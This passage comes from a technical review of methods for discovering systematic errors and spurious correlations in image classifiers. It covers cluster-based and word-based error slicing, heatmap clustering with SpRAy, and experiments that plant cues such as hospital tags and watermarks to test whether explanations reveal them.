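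The baseline is surprisingly high. After seeing a few random mistakes, people may be able to guess some conditions that make an object hard to recognise, such as poor visibility. A study without this baseline would have attributed all the correct descriptions to the clusters.

Domino's success also contrasts with its lower discovery rates in the same team's earlier tests. These networks were trained normally, and Domino's CLIP embeddings may be better at grouping photographs in ways that people can describe. But the difference between Domino and PlaneSpot wasn't statistically significant, and the experiment covered only one network and five objects.

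The check may slightly overcount correct descriptions for methods that select errors. The researchers took the matching photographs from the test images that the methods had clustered, so some may have been the same ones that the participant saw. Some of the 44 untested descriptions may also have described real but rare groups.

### Why a coherent cluster can mislead

The experiment found no evidence that a person's description of a cluster is more likely to be correct when it matches more of the images. For clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, 60% of descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. The correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06.

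This is probably due to the problem described in Section 5. Both methods use the network's errors to form clusters, so they can pick the misclassified images out of a group that the network mostly classifies correctly.

A common trait can also look significant. If 90% of ski photographs show snow, then most of the misclassified ones will probably show it too, and "skis on snow" will describe almost the whole cluster. But a trait this common can't explain a large drop in accuracy. If a share $q$ of a class has the trait and the network's accuracy on the class is $A$, accuracy on images with the trait can be below average by at most

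$$\frac{(1-q)(1-A)}{q}$$

If 90% of the images in a class show snow and the network's accuracy on the class is 70%, its accuracy on the snowy images can be at most 3.3 points lower. The gap is that large only if the network gets every image without snow right. At the same overall accuracy, a trait must be absent from at least 40% of the class before a gap of 20 points is possible. The random photographs shown beside each cluster in the experiment help the viewer judge how common a trait is.

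People also described the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. Everyone agreed on a cluster of broccoli on pizza, but many clusters had several traits that could have caused the errors. Asking two or three people to describe a cluster independently would provide more hypotheses to test and reduce the risk of settling on the first one.

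Testing new images can show that a description is too broad. Earlier researchers had found that an ImageNet network relied on hands to recognise tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, which suggested that it would fail on tench that nobody was holding. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 web photographs of tench in each of three situations. The network recognised all 40 held by people, 39 of the 40 in nets and 35 of the 40 underwater. Because it did almost as well on tench in nets as on tench held by people, missing hands alone don't explain the errors. The underwater result is less certain, since a difference of five errors between two sets of 40 would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

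Even a correct description of a group may not explain the errors. A COCO network had trouble with cups in sports stadiums. It might have relied on dining tables to recognize cups, or the cups might have been too small, since cups in a stadium are often far away and shrinking the photograph to the network's input size can leave only a few pixels of them. Cropping the photographs around the cups would help distinguish the two explanations.

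### Starting from words instead of clusters

If a person has to turn each cluster into a description and test it, one could start with descriptions and skip the clustering. *GH-ESD* does this for object detection and segmentation, where one photograph may contain both correct and incorrect predictions:

1. A large language model lists conditions that could make the task difficult, such as "bicycle lying on the ground".
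2. A vision-language model captions regions of sample images, and a language model turns recurring attributes into further hypotheses.
3. A vision-language model judges how well each object or error fits each hypothesis.
4. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

For the third step, the model answers yes or no to whether the hypothesis applies. Its raw scores for the two answers, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, give a matching score between 0 and 1:

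$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The method ranks the objects with a matching score above 0.5 and moves a window along the ranking. In each window it fits a line to the errors against the matching score, and it keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. The fit includes correctly handled objects, so errors that merely share a trait shouldn't produce a trend.

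Taking the steepest of many windows could pick up chance patterns, especially since a window may contain only five objects. The researchers also tried a rank correlation that had to be both strong and statistically significant. It identified valid hypotheses about equally well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 compared with 0.77, and the results were stable after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

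The paper introduces a benchmark, GESD, with more than 12,000 images from COCO, a driving dataset and a face dataset. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation network, and defined 21 error groups for each task. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these groups. Unlike the groups in dcbench and SpotCheck, these come from real mistakes by ordinary networks.

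The table shows precision on the detection task for different numbers of top-ranked images. FACTS is the only clustering method in the comparison. HiBug2, which searches combinations of attributes, used the same language model as *GH-ESD* here.

| | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug2 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| *GH-ESD* | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

FACTS did very badly, but it was designed for classifying whole images. To use it here, the researchers marked an entire photograph as an error if any box in it was wrong, which discards the location of the mistake. In a separate test with the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", judging whole images instead of individual faces lowered *GH-ESD*'s precision from 0.80 to 0.60. VISLIX, which clusters detections one by one, would have been a fairer comparison.

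The benchmark may also favour methods that start from words, because experts defined its groups as hypotheses in words. A group that is visually obvious but hard to name would be less likely to be included. The researchers also replaced every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer. This makes scoring cleaner but removes the stray errors that a method would have to ignore in a real audit.

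*GH-ESD* covered 90% of the expert groups with 102 hypotheses, 74% of which were relevant to one of those groups. HiBug2 covered 71% with 3,666 attribute combinations, 36% of which were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro both generated *GH-ESD*'s hypotheses and judged their relevance, so human judges would be a useful check.

*GH-ESD*'s advantage over clustering mostly disappears on ordinary image classification. *GH-ESD* and FACTS with Grad-CAM masks both had perfect precision at 10 on Waterbirds and CelebA. On NICO++, *GH-ESD* scored 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69 at the three correlation strengths, each within four points of the masked FACTS score in Section 7. The large lead on GESD is therefore stronger evidence about object detection than about clustering in general.

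Methods that start from words can also look beyond the test set if they can generate new images. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine objects with attributes to find prompts on which image generators fail, and produce 25 images for each prompt they test. Generated images could also be used to test a classifier on waterbirds on land when the test set has none, though the classifier might also fail on them because they look artificial.

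A word-based method can only test hypotheses that a person or model proposes. In *GH-ESD*, most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. Used alone, these reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for hypotheses drawn from image captions. Combining the two raised it to 0.73. Clusters could be another source of hypotheses from the data, especially for features such as a copyright tag that a language model might not propose. A vision-language model could then score every image, including the correctly classified ones, against the description of each hypothesized group, and the auditor could measure accuracy on all the images that fit.

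## Tests of attribution clustering on unknown spurious correlations

Clusters of heatmaps would be most valuable for finding spurious features that nobody suspects, but that ability is hard to test. Researchers already know what to look for when they plant a feature themselves, and they still have to show that the network uses any unplanted feature they find. In the aeroplane example in Section 6, clustering exposed the padding around the images and replacing it changed the network's score, showing that the network used it, but one success doesn't show how often the method works.

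### From a cluster to a cause

Suppose heatmap clustering picks out 100 photographs of waterbirds in front of trees, and the network misclassifies 40 of them. Concluding that the trees cause the errors means claiming that the photographs have trees in common, that the network relies on the trees, and that this reliance produces the errors.

To check that the photographs share the trees, someone who doesn't know which images are in the cluster can mark every image in the class that contains trees. Trees should be much more common inside the cluster than outside it. In a related check, *SAGE* (2026) compares clusters of CLIP embeddings with known spurious attributes and finds an imperfect match. But CLIP computes its embeddings without the classifier, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the classifier uses the attribute.

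To check whether the classifier relies on the background, the auditor can put a lake behind the same birds, as in Section 1, and measure how much the predictions change. Cutting and pasting may itself change the predictions, so the auditor should also paste the birds in front of different trees to measure that effect.

The network could rely on trees and still misclassify these birds for another reason, such as blur. To check this, the auditor counts how many of the errors the edit corrects. If swapping in the lake corrects 30 of the 40 errors and swapping in different trees corrects six, the original trees account for roughly 24. When errors come from a missing feature, the auditor adds it instead. For a missed collapsed lung, the auditor would add a chest drain to the X-ray and see whether the network now finds the disease.

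A classifier can rely strongly on a spurious feature and still make few errors because of it. Suppose a hospital tag is correlated with one class, and adding it to X-rays from other classes switches the prediction on 90% of them. If only 1% of those X-rays carry the tag, it causes errors on about 0.9% of them.

### Planted cues and single heatmaps

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a spurious cue to someone who doesn't know about it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

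They confirmed reliance by adding the cue to images. For a cue $c$ planted in class $j$, their spurious score is

$$P\left(\hat y(x^{+c}) = j \mid \hat y(x) \ne j\right)$$

where $x^{+c}$ is image $x$ with the cue added and $\hat y$ is the predicted label. It gives the share of images that switch to class $j$ when the cue appears. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and networks that scored below 0.1 for every cue counted as normal.

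They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network using a measure of visual similarity. They regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Relying network on images with the cue, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
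| Relying and normal networks, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Relying and normal networks, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when it was present, but barely marked the blur. On images without the tag, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the two networks. But an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and the difference doesn't identify a tag that isn't in the image.

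A highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it, because heatmaps from normal networks also tended to highlight the tag, although these networks ignored it. Their similarity to the ideal heatmap was 0.46 to 0.61 (last row).

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the user defines with example images. When the user tested for the cues, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, it revealed none of the cues. The other method ranked training images by their influence on a prediction, and it was useful only if the user already knew to choose a test image with the cue.

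In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them knew about possible spurious cues. Among those who didn't, the median rating for a network that relied on a cue was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made people more hesitant but not enough to reject the network. Among those who knew, only the group shown TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median of 2.

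### What pooling heatmaps can and can't fix

Adebayo and colleagues describe a user who inspects heatmaps one at a time, and they didn't test SpRAy, the method that clusters LRP heatmaps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that clustering might do better because many images don't contain the spurious cue, so their heatmaps can look fine even if the network relies on the cue in other images. If 5% of a class's images have a tag, a user who looks at 20 random heatmaps has a 36% chance of seeing no tag and a 38% chance of seeing only one. Clustering could group all the tagged images together.

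Pooling heatmaps helps users find the right images, so it partly addresses the difficulty seen in tests where users didn't know where to look. It can't help if the dataset has no images with the spurious cue. It also doesn't correct heatmaps that highlight a tag the network ignores. Those heatmaps could form a cluster, and a viewer would then see the same mistake in 100 images.

Adebayo and colleagues came closest to testing groups when they analyzed ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and clusters the segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it failed on the stripes and the blur. A quarter of several hundred tagged images might still supply enough tag segments to form a cluster.

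### SpRAy as a source of group labels

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy's clusters could replace the group labels that many retraining methods need. They used five tasks, each with two classes.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA blond | Blond or not | Gender |
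| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without breast cancer metastases | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender sampled 1,000 images for each of the first four tasks, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98% of images, which leaves two bias-conflicting groups of ten images. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split on the cue and 98% of the other class has the same cue value, which leaves one such group. Each group of ten has eight training and only two validation images. The follicle data already had a strong correlation, so they used it unchanged.

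The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each version and computed attributions at different layers. They applied the first step of spectral clustering, which turns the attributions into a few coordinates for each image, and plotted the result in two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels from these coordinates, so the researchers drew boundaries around clusters by hand and gave every image inside a boundary the same label for the cue.

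The table shows how well this worked for the rare groups. The numbers of correct images follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | True size of rare groups | Images labelled as belonging | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | no usable labels | – |
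| Blond, both versions | 10 per group | no usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 10 and 10 | none usable and 11 | – and 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

In the worst result, six of the 30 images are correct, about ten times the rate expected by chance, since only 2% of that class belongs to the group. A person looking through those 30 images might notice the bold watermark, but a retraining method would get four wrong labels for every right one. The follicle row is less certain because its group sizes don't match those in the paper's description of the dataset.

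These results are a best case for finding an unknown cue, because Delzer and Bender knew the cue while they tried different layers and settings and drew the clusters. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would get the same labels. Their failures are therefore more informative than their successes, especially their failure to recover gender, which they were looking for.

The success on Squares shows that attribution clustering, unlike the masks in Section 7, isn't restricted to cues in one place. The background covers almost the whole image, but attributions from a middle layer separated bright backgrounds from dark ones. Attributions from the penultimate layer worked less well on Squares, whereas the other datasets usually needed one of the last two layers. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't tell in advance which layer to use.

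### Why complex cues and rare groups cause trouble

A network can recognise gender from a beard, jawline, eyebrows, make-up or hairstyle. If it uses the beard in one photograph and the jawline in another, the two attributions may have little in common, even though both images belong in the same group. Background brightness, by contrast, is one simple signal that is similar in every image.

The hair-colour networks also relied less on the cue. Before any correction, their worst-group accuracy was 38% and 41%, compared with 2% and 12% on Squares. This gave SpRAy less to detect, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

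The watermark was a harder test than the copyright tag on horses because every image had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Images with opacity just above and just below the cut-off get different labels but probably have nearly the same attributions. Continuous variation isn't an obstacle by itself, though, since the background brightness in Squares varies continuously too. The watermark is also small and can blend into the background.

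Rare groups cause trouble because of how spectral clustering weighs a split. To divide a graph into parts $A$ and $B$, it approximately minimises

$$\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

Here $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the number of links between the parts, and $\text{vol}(A)$ is the sum of the link counts of the images in $A$. Suppose a class has 500 images with ten links each, and ten of them are rare images with 20 links in total to the rest. Separating the rare images gives a value of $20/100 + 20/4900 \approx 0.20$. Cutting the class into halves gives a lower, and so better, value of 0.16, even if it breaks 200 links. If the rare group had 250 images and the same 20 outside links, separating it would give 0.016.

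Ten images may also be too varied to show a common pattern, and in such small samples other features can line up with the class by chance. But imbalance doesn't explain every failure. In the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, SpRAy found nine of the ten rare images. The two hospitals supplied 250 images each of healthy tissue, yet SpRAy labelled only about two-thirds of these correctly, compared with the half expected from random guessing.

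### Retraining with SpRAy's labels

Delzer and Bender used both the true labels and SpRAy's labels in four retraining methods. DFR and group DRO appeared in earlier sections. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for the direction in feature space that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes differences along this direction, and RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty for sensitivity to it.

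A fifth method, CFKD, needs no group labels. It edits each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had help that the other methods did not have.

The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first uses true labels and the second uses SpRAy's.

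| | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
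| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

SpRAy's labels usually gave lower accuracy, but many of the differences may be noise. On Squares, SpRAy mislabelled at most seven of 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy rose by seven points on one version and P-ClArC's fell by nine on the other. The researchers chose settings by average group accuracy on the validation set, where misclassifying one image in a group of two lowers the average by 12.5 points.

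DFR did much worse here than in the ExMap experiments in Section 6. For most datasets it had only 32 images, eight per group, and the network had usually memorised them already, so there was hardly any loss left to reduce.

P-ClArC worked fairly well despite the poor watermark labels, probably because it uses only the cue's direction, which these labels preserve if their mistakes are random. In the version that usually worked best, that direction comes from the difference between the average features of images labelled with and without the cue. If a share $p$ of the first set and a share $n$ of the second are labelled correctly, random mistakes multiply this difference by $p+n-1$. For the people who weren't smiling, this is $0.20+0.99-1=0.19$, so the difference shrinks but keeps its direction. Mistakes that follow another feature, such as background colour, would also change the direction.

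Using SpRAy's labels did the clearest harm on Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy was 42.1% without correction. Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC raised it to 75.6%, 65.3% and 54.9% with true labels, but lowered it to 38.6%, 32.2% and 34.7% with SpRAy's labels. Average group accuracy rose slightly for all three methods with SpRAy's labels, so measuring only the average would have missed the drop.

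### The features nobody planted

SpRAy also found features that Delzer and Bender hadn't chosen. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric sample all of these images showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped them by the bar instead of by the hospital's colour cast. On the hair-colour task, it often grouped images by background colour.

These clusters count as failures under the label-accuracy scores, but the black bar may be exactly what someone looking for unsuspected correlations wants to find. Delzer and Bender left these features for future work, so the clusters show only that their images share a feature. Pasting the bar onto images of cancerous tissue and counting how many predictions change to "healthy" would test whether the classifier relies on it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a person still has to decide if an unusual cluster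 reflects valid or spurious behaviour, regardless of whether the attributions come from the pixels or an internal layer.

### Checks that change the images

Each Squares image is defined by two numbers, the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background. Delzer and Bender could therefore test the classifier's reliance on each more directly, by varying them separately and plotting the predictions. On the symmetric version, the predictions depended mostly on the background and barely on the square.

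In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) found cues for ImageNet classes without clustering. They trained a linear layer on CLIP embeddings and looked for words that a class's weights had moved towards, even though the words were unrelated to the class. They tested each cue on generated images, which are easier to control than real photographs, using 1,000 with the cue and 1,000 without. A CLIP model trained on ImageNet recognised every peafowl when the prompt mentioned only a peafowl. When the prompt also mentioned firemen, the model recognised 5.3% of the peafowl and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks, although the images contained no fire trucks. A separately trained ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl in these same images.

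The two sets contain different images rather than edited versions of the same ones, so adding firemen may also have changed the bird's size or position. That could explain some of the lost accuracy, but it hardly explains why so many peafowl were labeled fire trucks. The result for Bernese mountain dogs is less specific. Adding shrimp and pasta cut recognition from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of the images received the expected label, American lobster. Testing images with a different food beside the dog would show how much of the loss came from the shrimp.

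Another option is to remove information from the images and retrain. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that networks use the brain outline left when software removes the skull from a scan. They trained networks on 990 scans from patients and 990 from healthy people, and their analyses included spectral clustering of heatmaps. Accuracy was 71.1% on whole-head scans and 81.6% with the skull removed. It stayed at 81.6% when they also reduced the scans to pure black and white, which removes the brain's internal texture.

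A network can therefore do equally well without the texture. But retraining produces a new network, so this result doesn't show what the original one used. It also doesn't show that the outline is spurious, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and changes its shape. Whole-head scans reduced to black and white at the highest threshold reached 78.0%, so much of the improvement didn't require removing the skull.

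An auditor could use CFKD's edited images to test whether a classifier relies on a cue, without having to name the cue first. In one example from Delzer and Bender, the edit that made the network predict a smile left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder. An auditor could make such edits to the images in a suspicious cluster and check whether the same feature keeps changing. This requires someone who can recognise the change. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, where CFKD brought no improvement, Delzer and Bender couldn't tell what was wrong with the edited tissue images.
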